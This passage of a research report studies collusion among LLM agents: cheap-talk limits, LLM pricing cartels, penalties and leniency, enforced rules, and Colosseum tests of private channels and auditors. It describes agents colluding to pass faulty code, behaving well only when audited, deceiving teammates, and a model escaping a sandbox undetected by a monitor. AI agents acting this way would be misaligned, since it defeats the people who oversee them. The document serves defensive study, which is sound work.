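Shared errors let faults through when every agent is honest, but models that make similar mistakes may still differ greatly in their willingness to collude. In Vaid's experiments, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 resisted the cheat that most GPT-5.6 Luna agents copied. The code team would be safer choosing a second checker for its record on such tests than assuming that another developer's model will behave differently.

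### Different goals and credible messages

Agents with different goals have a reason to mislead each other, which limits what they can credibly say. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender that knows something the receiver doesn't and a receiver that acts on the sender's message. The sender loses nothing by sending a message, and the receiver can't verify it.

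In the code team, suppose the writer knows how safe a change is, a number m that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The checker chooses how lightly to review the change, a number y. The checker loses (y − m)², so it does best when y equals m. The writer loses (y − m − b)², so it does best when the review is lighter than that by b, the difference in their goals.

If the checker believed exact figures, the writer would add b to every one, and the checker would learn not to believe them. Sobel and Crawford showed that the writer can credibly report only which of several ranges contains m. The checker then acts on the midpoint of that range. When m is on the boundary between two ranges, the writer must prefer neither report, or it would gain by misreporting values near the boundary. The writer's preferred review at that point, b above the boundary, must therefore be halfway between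 the two midpoints, which makes each range 4b longer than the one below it.

If there are N ranges and the lowest has length L, their lengths add up to

NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Since L must be positive, N ranges are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. The largest possible N is 7 when b = 0.01 and 3 when b = 0.05. With b = 0.05, the three ranges have lengths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, so the writer's most favourable report covers more than half of all changes. When b is 0.25 or more, only one range is possible, so the writer's reports carry no information.

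This is only an upper limit. Lecture slides from Columbia University give the general theorem, under which an equilibrium also exists for every smaller number of ranges. Agents may therefore communicate less than their goals would allow.

In *Agents That Model Agents*, Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues (2026) apply the result to LLM agents that manage mobile networks. They express it as a capacity of at most log₂ N bits, where N is the number of possible messages, so the limit is 2.8 bits for seven messages and zero for one. They conclude that how closely the agents' goals agree limits credible communication more than bandwidth does, but acknowledge that nobody has yet adapted such limits to the imperfect rationality of LLMs.

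This limit applies to any claim the receiver can't check, however the sender conveys it, so the operator doesn't have to find every residual channel, as they would with a cap on message length. But it protects the operator only if the agents' goals differ on the matter they might collude about. A writer and a checker may want very different things from the code in general and still both gain if today's faulty change goes live, in which case b is close to zero on that question. Colluders may also need only two distinguishable messages, which are possible whenever b is below 0.25. Evidence that the receiver can check, or a reputation built up over many rounds, could let them communicate more.

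The limit also applies to honest reports. If the operator rewards the writer for finishing changes and the checker for finding faults, the checker has less reason to believe what the writer says about the risks. The checker would then need direct access to test results and logs.

Making the channel less reliable could help the agents. *Noisy talk* shows that, in the same model, a small amount of noise can raise welfare for almost every value of b. So an operator who garbles messages between agents with different goals can't assume that they will coordinate less well.

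### Pricing agents that differ

Pricing experiments test more directly whether differences between agents prevent collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents repeatedly set prices without exchanging messages. Most of the agents ran on a DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The prompt told patient agents to use a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient agents to consider only current profit. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds, and a run ended early if prices stayed close together for 100 rounds.

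With two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47 and the price that maximised their joint profit was about $1.92.

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Models with 32 and 14 billion parameters | $1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
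| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

The effects of patience and information fit the theory of repeated games. A single seller can undermine collusion if it is impatient or may not notice cheating. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the threshold for δ was 1/2. If the other player notices cheating only with probability v, the threshold rises to 2/(2 + 2v) under Keppo and colleagues' formula, which is 2/3 when v = 1/2.

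Using models of different sizes hardly lowered the price. Prices took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195, but the larger model set a high price and the smaller one learned to follow. The models differed only mildly, since both came from the same DeepSeek family. Pairing an LLM with a Q-learning agent, a much simpler program that learns to set prices by trial and error, had more effect. Prices never settled and ended only 2% to 8% above the competitive level.

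Adding sellers did not lower the price at first. Three agents settled at $2.00, which was higher than the price two agents charged. This is exactly the price that maximises three sellers' joint profit under the study's demand formula. It is also a round number, so it may have been an easy focal point.

The figures for larger groups also understate how far prices remained above competitive levels. Keppo and colleagues compared every group's prices with a competitive price of $1.47, but under their formula that price falls to about $1.37 with three sellers, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. The agents charged about 46%, 23% and 15% above those prices. The figure for five sellers is also based on the lowest price in the final round, because their prices never settled. Adding a fourth and fifth seller weakened collusion but did not restore competition.

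Impatience probably doesn't explain why the five sellers failed to settle. In Ivaldi and colleagues' basic model, five sellers can collude if their discount factor δ is at least 0.8, and these agents had instructions to use 0.95. They may have found it harder to converge on one price, in which case the limit was more on their ability to coordinate than on their incentive to do so.

Agents using a stronger model also continued to collude a good deal when they differed from one another. Keppo and colleagues ran five games per condition with GPT-5-mini. Two identical patient agents set prices 57% above the competitive level, compared with 36% when their patience differed and 42% when only one could see its rival's prices. These differences therefore reduced the overcharge by about a third at most.

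## Changing rewards and enforcing rules

The limits discussed so far make it harder for agents to coordinate. An operator can also try to make collusion unprofitable without limiting coordination, which is how governments mostly deal with cartels. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the methods used against human collusion into five groups and proposes a version of each for AI agents.

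| Mechanism | Used on people | Proposed for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, bans from public contracts, prison | Lower scores, loss of tools or memory, exclusion |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first cartel member to confess | Immunity or a bounty for the first agent to report |
| Monitoring and auditing | Statistical screening of bids and prices | Full logs, overseer agents, random audits |
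| Market design | Sealed bids, help for new competitors | Delayed or partial information, changing partners, mixed models |
| Governance | Staff rotation, independent observers | Separate teams to run and to oversee agents, staged deployment, a shutdown switch |

Most of the market-design proposals limit information, contact or similarity, like those in earlier sections. The other four groups barely change how well agents can coordinate.

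### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a checker on the code team gains 10 by passing a faulty change, and the operator catches it with probability 0.2. A penalty F deters the checker if 0.2 × F > 10, so F must exceed 50. This assumes the checker keeps the 10 even when caught. If the operator takes the gain back, the checker's expected gain is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × F, so any penalty above 40 is enough.

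The probability of detection in this calculation depends on auditing. If the operator audits one change in five at random and always recognises collusion, the probability is 0.2. If the audits recognise it only half the time, the probability falls to 0.1 and the penalty has to exceed 100. Idowu and colleagues recommend both random audits and audits triggered by suspicious behaviour, because agents may learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. If the checker can tell which changes the operator will audit, the probability of detection for the rest is zero, and no penalty is large enough to deter collusion on them.

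False alarms raise the required penalty too. If the operator also penalises honest checkers 5% of the time, colluding adds only 0.15 to the probability of being penalised, so the penalty must exceed 10/0.15, or about 67. Honest checkers then lose more than 3 per change on average, and may start to avoid anything that looks like collusion, such as asking the writer which lines are fragile.

The size of the penalty needed depends heavily on what the operator penalises. In the review task where agents accepted work without seeing the log, accepting was worth 7.4 points more than rejecting. An operator who penalises agents only for accepting *wrong* work will catch 13% of these acceptances, so the penalty must exceed 7.4/0.13, or about 57 points. With partners that are right 95% of the time, it must exceed 180. Luo and colleagues prove that this threshold grows without limit as agents become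 more competent. (They put it at about 11 for partners that are right 87% of the time, which is the same result on a scale where a right verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1.) If the operator instead penalises the missing log, which software can always detect, any penalty above 7.4 should be enough. But this assumes that agents respond to incentives, and a penalty of 10 did little to pairs that were already colluding until someone explained the penalty to them.

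Penalties can also depend on the amount of harm. Suppose colluding sellers who overcharge by x earn 10x − 5x², which is highest at x = 1. An expected fine of 3, whatever the overcharge, leaves x = 1 as the best choice because it reduces the earnings from every overcharge equally. Expected damages of 5x lower the best choice to x = 0.5. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, describes an economic model of cartels with the same result, in which fixed fines alone don't change the cartel's price but damages lower it. Similarly, a flat penalty gives a checker that has already decided to collude no reason to prefer a small fault to a serious one.

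### Paying agents to report each other

Leniency for informers gives each colluder a reason to betray the others. In 2016 the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers €2.93 billion. One member, MAN, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

Suppose the writer and the checker each gain 10 from a faulty change, and the penalty is only 30. If both keep quiet, each expects 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4, so the penalty alone doesn't deter them. The operator then offers immunity to the first agent that reports the plan before the change goes live. If either agent reports, neither gains the 10, and the one without immunity gets the penalty of 30. If both report, each is equally likely to be first. The table shows what one agent can expect.

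| Its choice | Partner stays silent | Partner reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 4 | −30 |
| Report, with immunity | 0 | −15 |
| Report, with immunity and a reward of 5 | 5 | −12.5 |

With immunity alone, reporting is better than staying silent only if the agent thinks its partner is more than about 21% likely to report. With a reward of 5, reporting is better whatever the partner does.

Copies that expect each other to choose alike, as in the earlier review game, may not respond like this. Both staying silent is worth 4 each and both reporting is worth −12.5 each, so they stay silent. Reporting looks better only if r/2 − 15 > 4, which means the reward r must exceed 38. But any reward above 30 exceeds the penalty that the other agent pays, so the pair can profit by staging plots and taking turns to report them, a kind of exploitation that Idowu and colleagues warn about. A larger penalty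 F doesn't have this problem, because copies that both stay silent each expect 10 − 0.2F, which is negative once F exceeds 50.

It isn't clear that LLM copies reason this way. When an auditor questioned colluding GPT-6-Luna agents, they never lied to protect their partners, but an agent that has to come forward unprompted might behave differently.

Repeated contact weakens leniency for rivals as well as copies. If δ is the weight on the next round, silence is worth 4/(1 − δ) in total, or 40 when δ = 0.9, so a single reward of 5 no longer gives an agent enough reason to report. Colluders may also retaliate against an agent that reports them. Idowu and colleagues describe a rule by the economist Banerjee for retaliation between sellers. The first seller to cut its price gets a guaranteed revenue only if the others respond by cutting theirs. If the guarantee works, sellers race to cut prices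 and the operator never has to pay it.

*Breaking the Secret* (2026) tests a similar scheme on agents that control physical bodies such as robots. Each agent puts down an honesty deposit, which it loses if it colludes. Agents that report others also put down a deposit, which discourages false accusations. A large enough honesty deposit cut collusion to nearly zero in most scenarios. Removing the reward for reporting weakened the scheme most. Without cryptographic protection for reporters, agents expected retaliation and stayed silent. The reward pool grows with the group, and a group of five has a pool of four deposits. If the money comes from the other four members' deposits, a group that stages a plot to collect the reward gains nothing overall. For the same reason, copies that pool their earnings would gain nothing by reporting a real plot.

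### Blame, identity and honest cooperation

Sanctions and leniency both depend on the operator knowing whom to punish. Idowu and colleagues point out that investigators can trace a human cartel to particular decisions by particular people, but it is very hard to tell which part of a model or its training produced a collusive outcome. It may be just as hard to tell which agent was responsible. An operator who can't tell might fine the whole code team whenever a fault goes live, but then an honest approver that discovers the fault a day later has a reason to hide it.

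Agents are also easy to copy, reset and alter. A developer could change a penalized model by 1% and release it under a new name with a clean reputation. If an agent has an even chance of escaping its penalty this way, the threshold of 50 doubles to 100. This mostly affects open markets where agents belong to many owners, because an operator that runs all its own agents can keep track of them. The operator's problem is instead that a fine has little effect on an LLM agent unless it appears in the agent's instructions or affects its training.

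The third difficulty is telling collusion from cooperation or coincidence. Models with similar training may act alike without any arrangement, and a detector would need to know how honest agents behave in that setting to recognise a departure. Reports from other agents don't fully solve this. An agent may file false reports against a competitor, or it may take part in a collusive pattern without representing it as collusion, and so have nothing to report. The measures can also interfere with each other, since an agent that can't communicate freely with a person can't claim leniency.

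### LLM sellers and the wording of prompts

Researchers have tested these ideas most in markets, because economists can calculate what prices would be without collusion. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote down plans for its next turn. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and nobody told them to collude or told them that their competitor was a program. As in Keppo and colleagues' two-seller games, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price, which maximises joint profit, was 1.92.

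The researchers ran 21 games with each of two prompts, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. The first prompt ended by telling the agent not to undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales. Over the last 50 rounds, prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. They averaged 1.69 with the second prompt and were substantially higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price. When the researchers asked, agents with the first prompt also knew that undercutting leads to more sales, so the second prompt hadn't simply taught them something new.

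Fish and colleagues then looked for a cause in the agents' written plans. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but most of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such plans affected prices, they went back to earlier points in the games, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. This raised its price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. These changes are only about 4% of the monopolist's markup, but they are evidence that plans to avoid retaliation helped to keep prices up.

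Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits, which should weaken collusion in theory, made almost no difference (1.685, compared with 1.689). In auctions, agents earned 11.5% of the item's value when the prompt stressed that low bids increase profits, and 0.6% when it stressed that high bids win more often. Newer models behave similarly. GPT-5.2 agents charged 1.79 on average with the first pricing prompt. Garra repeated the pricing experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found prices above the competitive level in 76% of games with the first prompt and 29% with the second. An operator editing a prompt could therefore accidentally create or remove much of this behaviour.

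### Dividing a market

Sellers can also collude by each keeping to its own product. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two firms that chose how much to produce of two products, A and B. The price of each product was 100 − Q/2, where Q was the total quantity. One firm's unit costs were 40 for A and 50 for B, and the other's were the reverse. The agents running the firms used the same model, played 50 rounds without exchanging messages, and could see the results of the previous 15 rounds.

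With these numbers, competing firms would each make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other. The price would be about 63, and each firm would earn 1,444 per round. If each firm made only its cheaper product, it would earn the most by selling 60 units at 70, for 1,800 per round. Dividing the market is therefore worth about 356 per round to each firm.

In a representative game with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only seller of one product, and consumers' benefit was about 27% lower than under competition. Many of the six models divided the market, though only a few also restricted production enough to hurt consumers. Lin and colleagues note that firms that had left a market didn't return, even though returning would have been profitable in the short run. By the formulas above, a firm could earn an extra 200 in one round by making 20 units of its rival's product. The researchers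 infer that the agents expected retaliation. Some of the agents' notes support this, but others just describe the abandoned product as unprofitable, and an agent that had stopped experimenting would behave the same way.

### A prompt rule and an enforced rule

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) used a version of this market to compare a written rule with an enforced one. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the same model in three pairs and different models in the other three. In one condition, firms had no rule against collusion, and in another, a fixed text in their prompts prohibited it. In the third, software monitored the public quantities for signs of market division and issued warnings, then fines, and finally suspension. Fines rose from 35% to 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and firms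 that went back to competing could earn relief.

The researchers graded each game from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much the firms specialised and dominated their products compared with competing firms. They ran 90 games per condition.

| | No rule | Rule in prompt | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Grade 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
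| Grade 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement reduced the average grade in all six pairings. The prompt rule had mixed effects, lowering the grade from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but raising it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed the fines around the deterrence condition above. In Lin and colleagues' market, where dividing the market is worth 356 per round, a 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630. That fine would deter a firm if it were imposed for at least 56% of the rounds in which the firm colluded. At the 100% rate, fining 20% of those rounds would be enough.

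The enforced rule didn't work purely by deterrence. The software took action in 81 of the 90 games and issued 427 fines, nearly five per game, so firms often changed course only after being penalised, or didn't change at all. The fines themselves account for part of the fall in profit. Under enforcement, firms also received a notice every round with their status, the penalties and how to recover, while the text of the prompt rule never changed. The experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of this feedback.

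The software fined firms for largely the same patterns that the researchers used to grade them, so firms that found another way to keep prices high would have received a good grade. The researchers acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

Garra's comparison measures prices directly, using Fish and colleagues' market. A warning in the prompt reduced prices but left some above the competitive level. When expected damages grew with the overcharge, prices under the first prompt fell close to that level and no longer differed clearly from prices under the second. Adding another active seller had the strongest effect, pushing prices below the competitive benchmark for the larger market. Both studies suggest that an operator shouldn't rely on a written prohibition alone.

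### A participant that won't play along

One seller that ignores the others' threats can sometimes break up a cartel. A seller's regret here is the gap between what it would have earned by charging the single best price in every round and what it actually earned. A *no-regret* strategy makes the average gap shrink towards zero over time, and fairly simple learning rules can do this.

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies N sellers with no costs who set prices between 0 and 1, where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. AI agents can keep the price at 1 by threatening to cut it. Then one seller, whose profit is no higher than the median, switches to a no-regret strategy. This seller is meant to represent a person who sets prices by hand.

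With many sellers, a typical colluder gets only a small share of the profit, and collusion is stable only if the colluder couldn't earn more by switching strategy. But a no-regret seller earns about as much as the best fixed price would have. If that amount is small, the other sellers must usually have charged low prices, since otherwise a fixed price just below theirs would have earned a lot. Collina and colleagues prove that with N sellers, the average price falls to the order of (ln N + 1)/N. This expression is 0.33 for ten sellers and 0.06 for a hundred, although the true limit may be a constant multiple of it.

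However, the price can stay near 1 if the seller that switches is the most profitable one. It can also stay near 1, however many sellers there are, if the AI agents notice the switch and settle on a new arrangement, which LLM agents that read the price history might well do. With M no-regret sellers, the average price is at most about M/e^(M−1) whatever the other sellers do. This limit is 0.74 for two no-regret sellers, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five, so an operator dealing with adaptable agents would want several no-regret sellers.

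Regulators could also require sellers to have low regret, and audit them, without having to prove any agreement between them. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) shows that the ordinary measure of regret is too weak, because two sellers can pass it while charging high prices. The paper proposes a stricter measure, calibrated regret, which is roughly how much a seller would have gained by replacing each price it used with another. A rival can still manipulate a seller that passes this test, but if both sellers pass, prices must be competitive.

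Operators can also protect an agent that stops colluding. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes a market in which buyers commit temporarily to sellers that offer low enough prices, so a seller that cuts its price keeps some customers even if its rivals retaliate. After retraining in this market, pricing algorithms charged 1.5647 instead of 1.6461, which closed about 47% of the gap to the competitive price. Foxabbott and colleagues likewise change the game instead of the agents, and they support three such interventions with proofs and experiments on learning agents.

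On the code team, a checker that follows only its own record of finding faults would be the counterpart of a no-regret seller. A seller that cuts prices takes customers from the whole cartel without anyone's permission, but an honest checker can stop a faulty change only if it has a veto. The operator could protect the checker from retaliation by never letting its score depend on the writer's later verdicts.

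### From markets to oversight

The pricing experiments are good evidence that LLM agents can settle on a mutually profitable pattern without messages or instructions to collude, but weaker evidence that agents would work together against the people overseeing them. The prompts told the sellers to maximise profit and didn't tell them to protect consumers, so the sellers were following their instructions when they kept prices high at consumers' expense. A checker that hides a fault violates its instructions. An agent that raises prices for its owner might never hide a fault, and one that readily covers for other agents might be bad at setting prices.

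Colluding on price is also quite different from colluding against an overseer. Every seller can see a price, which is a single number, and an agent that gets it wrong loses a little profit and tries again, up to 300 times in Fish and colleagues' experiment. A writer and a checker that want to get a fault past an operator may have only one attempt, and they have to agree on a particular fault and keep it hidden. Collusion on price therefore doesn't show that agents could do this. Failure to collude on price wouldn't prove much either, since a plan against an overseer may need only one agent to keep quiet.

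High prices don't prove that sellers coordinated. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) presents a model in which two short-sighted firms choose their pricing algorithms independently and have no channel for collusion, yet prices repeatedly rise to collusive levels. An investigator would need other evidence, such as knowledge of how the algorithms work. Operators can get this evidence more easily than most regulators because they can rerun an agent from a saved point with one thing changed, as Fish and colleagues did.

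Luo and colleagues' review task is closer to oversight than any of these markets, because its agents break an explicit rule about checking each other's work. The deterrence condition applies in both settings, but the probability of getting caught is much harder to estimate in oversight. A regulator can compare a price with the competitive price, but an operator whose audits find no faults in the approved code can't easily tell whether the checker is honest or the audits missed something.

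## Testing whether a restriction works

An operator can learn more about a checker by planting faults than by auditing approved code, because the operator then knows how many faults there were to find. Planted faults can also test a restriction. The operator runs the team on the same work with and without it and compares the results. A full test has five steps:

1. Write down what the team should achieve, as a score. For the code team, this could be the share of good changes that go live and the share of planted faults that the checkers stop.
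2. Run the team many times without the restriction.
3. Apply the restriction at several strengths, with the same changes and the same planted faults.
4. At each strength, measure both the unwanted coordination and the useful work lost.
5. Repeat all of this with agents that are good at coordinating and are trying to collude, and give them time to adapt to each limit.

Suppose the operator tests a cap on message length and gets these (invented) results.

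| Cap per message | Faults passed by ordinary agents | Faults passed by agents trying to collude | Good changes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 70% | 95% |
| 1,000 characters | 4% | 68% | 94% |
| 200 characters | 5% | 65% | 85% |
| 50 characters | 9% | 20% | 60% |

Testing only ordinary agents would make the cap look harmful, because at 50 characters honest warnings no longer fit and more faults get through. Against agents that are trying to collude, the same cap prevents most of the damage. Whether it is worth having depends on how often the team colludes. If the team colludes a fraction c of the time, it passes 4 + 66c percent of faults without a cap and 9 + 11c percent with the 50-character cap. The cap therefore lets fewer faults through only if c is above 1/11, or about 9%, and it also blocks more than a third of the good changes.

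### Why the agents have to try

A test with ordinary agents measures capacity and propensity together. If a pair is willing to collude in 10% of runs and succeeds in 80% of those, the operator sees collusion in 8% of runs. A restriction that halves the pair's success rate lowers this to 4%, but so does a sterner prompt that halves its willingness. The results look the same, but the prompt's effect may vanish when somebody rewords it, as happened with the offers of a private channel in *Voluntary Collusion*.

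A test of single agents shows how large the difference can be. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported it in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs. When it did try to break out of the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alarm 45% of the time. That is only about 16% of all runs, but 45% is the relevant figure if something later stops the model from refusing. Even 45% may be wrong for a model that never refuses, since the runs it refused may have differed from the rest.

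The simplest way to get agents that are willing to collude is to tell them to, though here too the wording matters. *Colosseum*, the framework for auditing collusion in which researchers give agents secret channels, compared several instructions. Two agents told to maximise their joint reward gained a bigger advantage over their teammates than two told to deceive and manipulate. An operator who tried only the most aggressive instruction would have underestimated what the pair could do.

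Training can go further than instructions. One participant in the 2026 online debate about the meaning of collusion proposed building "model organisms" of collusion, models that are simply very good at coordinating with one another, to find out which countermeasures work in the worst case. The name comes from the fruit flies and mice that biologists study. Results from tests without such training can be badly misleading. In Hugging Face's number-sorting exercise, small agents went from nearly always failing to usually succeeding after an inexpensive round of training.

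The agents should also train under the restriction. Agents that have only written long messages may fail to collude under a length cap because it is new to them, and the operator would mistake this for a lasting effect. Tests with trained colluders can show that a limit fails, but they can't prove that it is safe, because a stronger model or better training might have succeeded where these agents failed.

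### Regret and coalition advantage

*Colosseum* measures collusion with tasks called *distributed constraint optimization problems*, in which each agent controls some of the decisions and the team's score is a sum of terms that depend on those decisions. In one task, modelled on the work-tracking software Jira, each agent plays an engineer who can claim at most one ticket. The team gains points for finishing tickets, especially urgent ones, and loses points when an agent takes work it has few skills for or when two agents claim the same ticket. The agents exchange messages for several rounds before they choose.

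Since each agent acts once and the score follows a known formula, an auditor can work out what would have happened if one agent had chosen differently, without running the agents again. This gives three measures:

- *Overall regret* is the best total the team could have reached minus the total it did reach.
- An *agent's regret* is the most it could have earned, with everyone else's choices unchanged, minus what it did earn.
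- *Coalition advantage* is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it.

Suppose agents A, B, C and D each choose one of five tickets, worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 points. If two agents choose the same ticket, both get nothing. The best possible total is 10 + 8 + 6 + 4 = 28. A and B agree in private to take the two best tickets. They tell C and D, who believe them, that the ticket worth 6 is on hold.

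| Agent | Earned | Could have earned | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The team earned 24 out of a possible 28, so overall regret is 4. The worst possible total is 0, so regret on a scale from 0 to 1 is 4/28, or 0.14. Coalition advantage is (2 + 4)/2 − 0 = 3.

If C and D ignore the false claim and take the tickets worth 6 and 4, the team reaches 28 and every regret is zero. Coalition advantage is also zero, even though A and B arranged to keep the best tickets for themselves. Under Foxabbott and colleagues' definition, this is collusion if A and B would have earned less without the arrangement and C and D would have earned more. *Colosseum* defines collusion as steering the team away from its objective, so this isn't collusion under its definition.

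An advantage can also appear without collusion. If C and D had overlooked the ticket worth 6, the figures would be the same. The auditor therefore has to compare each result with that of a team that had no opportunity to collude. The auditor also has to know which agents to treat as the coalition, which is easy in an experiment but not in a real deployment. A team of six contains 15 possible pairs, and a few will probably have a high advantage by luck.

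A second model reads the messages and scores them from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5 (collusion is clear and central). Using both measures distinguishes agents that plan to collude and do so, agents that plan to collude but don't act on it, and agents whose actions favour each other although their messages look innocent.

### Nineteen models with a private channel

The main experiment covered 19 models. In the control condition, all the agents shared one public channel. In the unprompted condition, two agents chosen at random also had a private channel. Their instructions didn't mention collusion and described both channels the same way. In the prompted condition, the pair also had instructions to maximise its joint reward. The table gives the number of models whose results were higher than in the control condition.

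| | Unprompted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Judge's score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The researchers take the first column as a sign of hidden collusion because more models changed their actions than changed their conversations. The significance tests in their appendix don't support this. If the private channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to go up or down, at least 11 of 19 would go up about 32% of the time. At least 15 would go up only about 1% of the time, so the prompted result is much harder to attribute to chance. The average rise in the unprompted condition was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19.

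The judge's score rose reliably, by 0.51 points on average (interval 0.35 to 0.71). So the private channel changed what agents said to each other, but there is no good evidence that it changed what the typical model did. The table misleadingly suggests nearly the opposite because it counts any rise in advantage, however small, but counts only rises of at least a full point in the judge's score. According to the appendix, unprompted collusion consists mainly of attempts in conversation.

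Even the word "attempts" may be too strong. On one version of the judge's scale, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, and a rise of half a point could come from two agents sensibly dividing up work. In the researchers' example of an unprompted private message, which an operator would be glad to see on the public channel, an agent says which task it will take and why, and suggests that its partner take another so that they cover more ground.

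The researchers also checked the judge against three people who rated 36 conversations. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The judge's agreement with the people's median rating was 0.67 for a simple question about whether collusion occurred, but only 0.37 and 0.42 for two questions about influencing or deceiving other agents. People also agreed with each other less on those two questions.

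GPT-4.1-mini may have behaved differently. The researchers ran it on 50 versions of the task instead of 10, and its coalition advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. But they picked this model because its advantage had looked high, and the 50 versions seem to include the original 10. The true effect is therefore probably smaller than 2.18, and the lower end of the interval was already close to zero.

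A private channel can have much clearer effects in a competitive game. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* searched 1,869 private messages from 31 games of Liar's Bar for several kinds of collusive content, such as telling a partner about a bluff, and found every kind in every game. Those agents had accepted an offer of a secret channel and had opponents to beat, whereas the agents in *Colosseum* shared a goal with their teammates. Results from either setting may not apply well to a code team, so the operator should test the team on the kind of work it does.

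### Plans that came to nothing

Some agents in the prompted condition planned to collude but then didn't choose the actions that would have benefited them. The researchers call this "collusion on paper". To check whether other agents had claimed the good tickets first, they let the colluders choose before everyone else in a test with Kimi-K2-Instruct. This made no significant difference, and the pair didn't take the better tickets that were available.

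These agents were willing to collude but could not turn a plan into matching actions. An operator who read only their messages would overestimate the danger, and one who looked only at their actions would miss that they had tried. Missing the attempt seems worse, because a new version of the model could carry out the same plan even if what the agents want stays the same. A test should therefore record attempts and successes separately. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) does this with groups of agents that vote between two options. Collusion succeeds if every colluder votes for the option the colluders want to win, and a detector's results can differ considerably depending on whether it has to catch every attempt or only the successes.

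### Agents that control shared resources

Which agents collude can matter as much as how well they communicate. In *Colosseum*'s hospital task, most agents run a department such as surgery or radiology, and one agent, the provisioner, moves supplies between hospitals. The researchers told coalitions to pursue one of three goals: to gain quietly without harming the overall result, to gain no matter how much it harmed the others, or to do as much damage as possible even if it harmed themselves.

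Coalitions that included the provisioner mostly achieved their goals. When they tried to gain quietly, their own regret was low (0.02 to 0.08) and overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, about the same as without a coalition, so an operator watching only the hospitals' overall performance would have noticed nothing. When they tried to do damage, overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30. Coalitions of departments alone did worse. Those trying to gain quietly had regrets of 0.20 to 0.32, and those trying to do damage raised overall regret to between 0.13 and 0.20 with GPT models and hardly at all with Kimi-K2-Instruct.

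The coalitions had a private channel in both cases, so a message limit that looked adequate when only departments colluded could fail badly once the provisioner joined them. In the code team, the approver has the provisioner's role, so a test that lets only writers and checkers collude leaves out the coalition that could do the most harm.

Public links also affected the results. The pair with a private channel showed less unprompted collusion when every agent could talk publicly to every other. When several agents each spread a false claim about a different teammate, the others often rejected these claims in networks where they could easily check with someone else. Sparse networks make it harder for a large group to agree on a plan, but they may make a small coalition more effective by keeping its victims from talking to each other.

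### Two countermeasures

The researchers tested two countermeasures, an auditor for the private channel and a reliable record of the facts.

The auditor was another copy of the agents' model, GPT-5.4-mini. It read the private messages and posted a report on the public channel whenever it found the pair coordinating over tickets. Across 40 versions of the Jira task in which agents were told to collude, coalition advantage fell from 3.80 without the audit to 0.42 with it. The 95% interval for the reduction is 0.71 to 6.06, so the audit very likely helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

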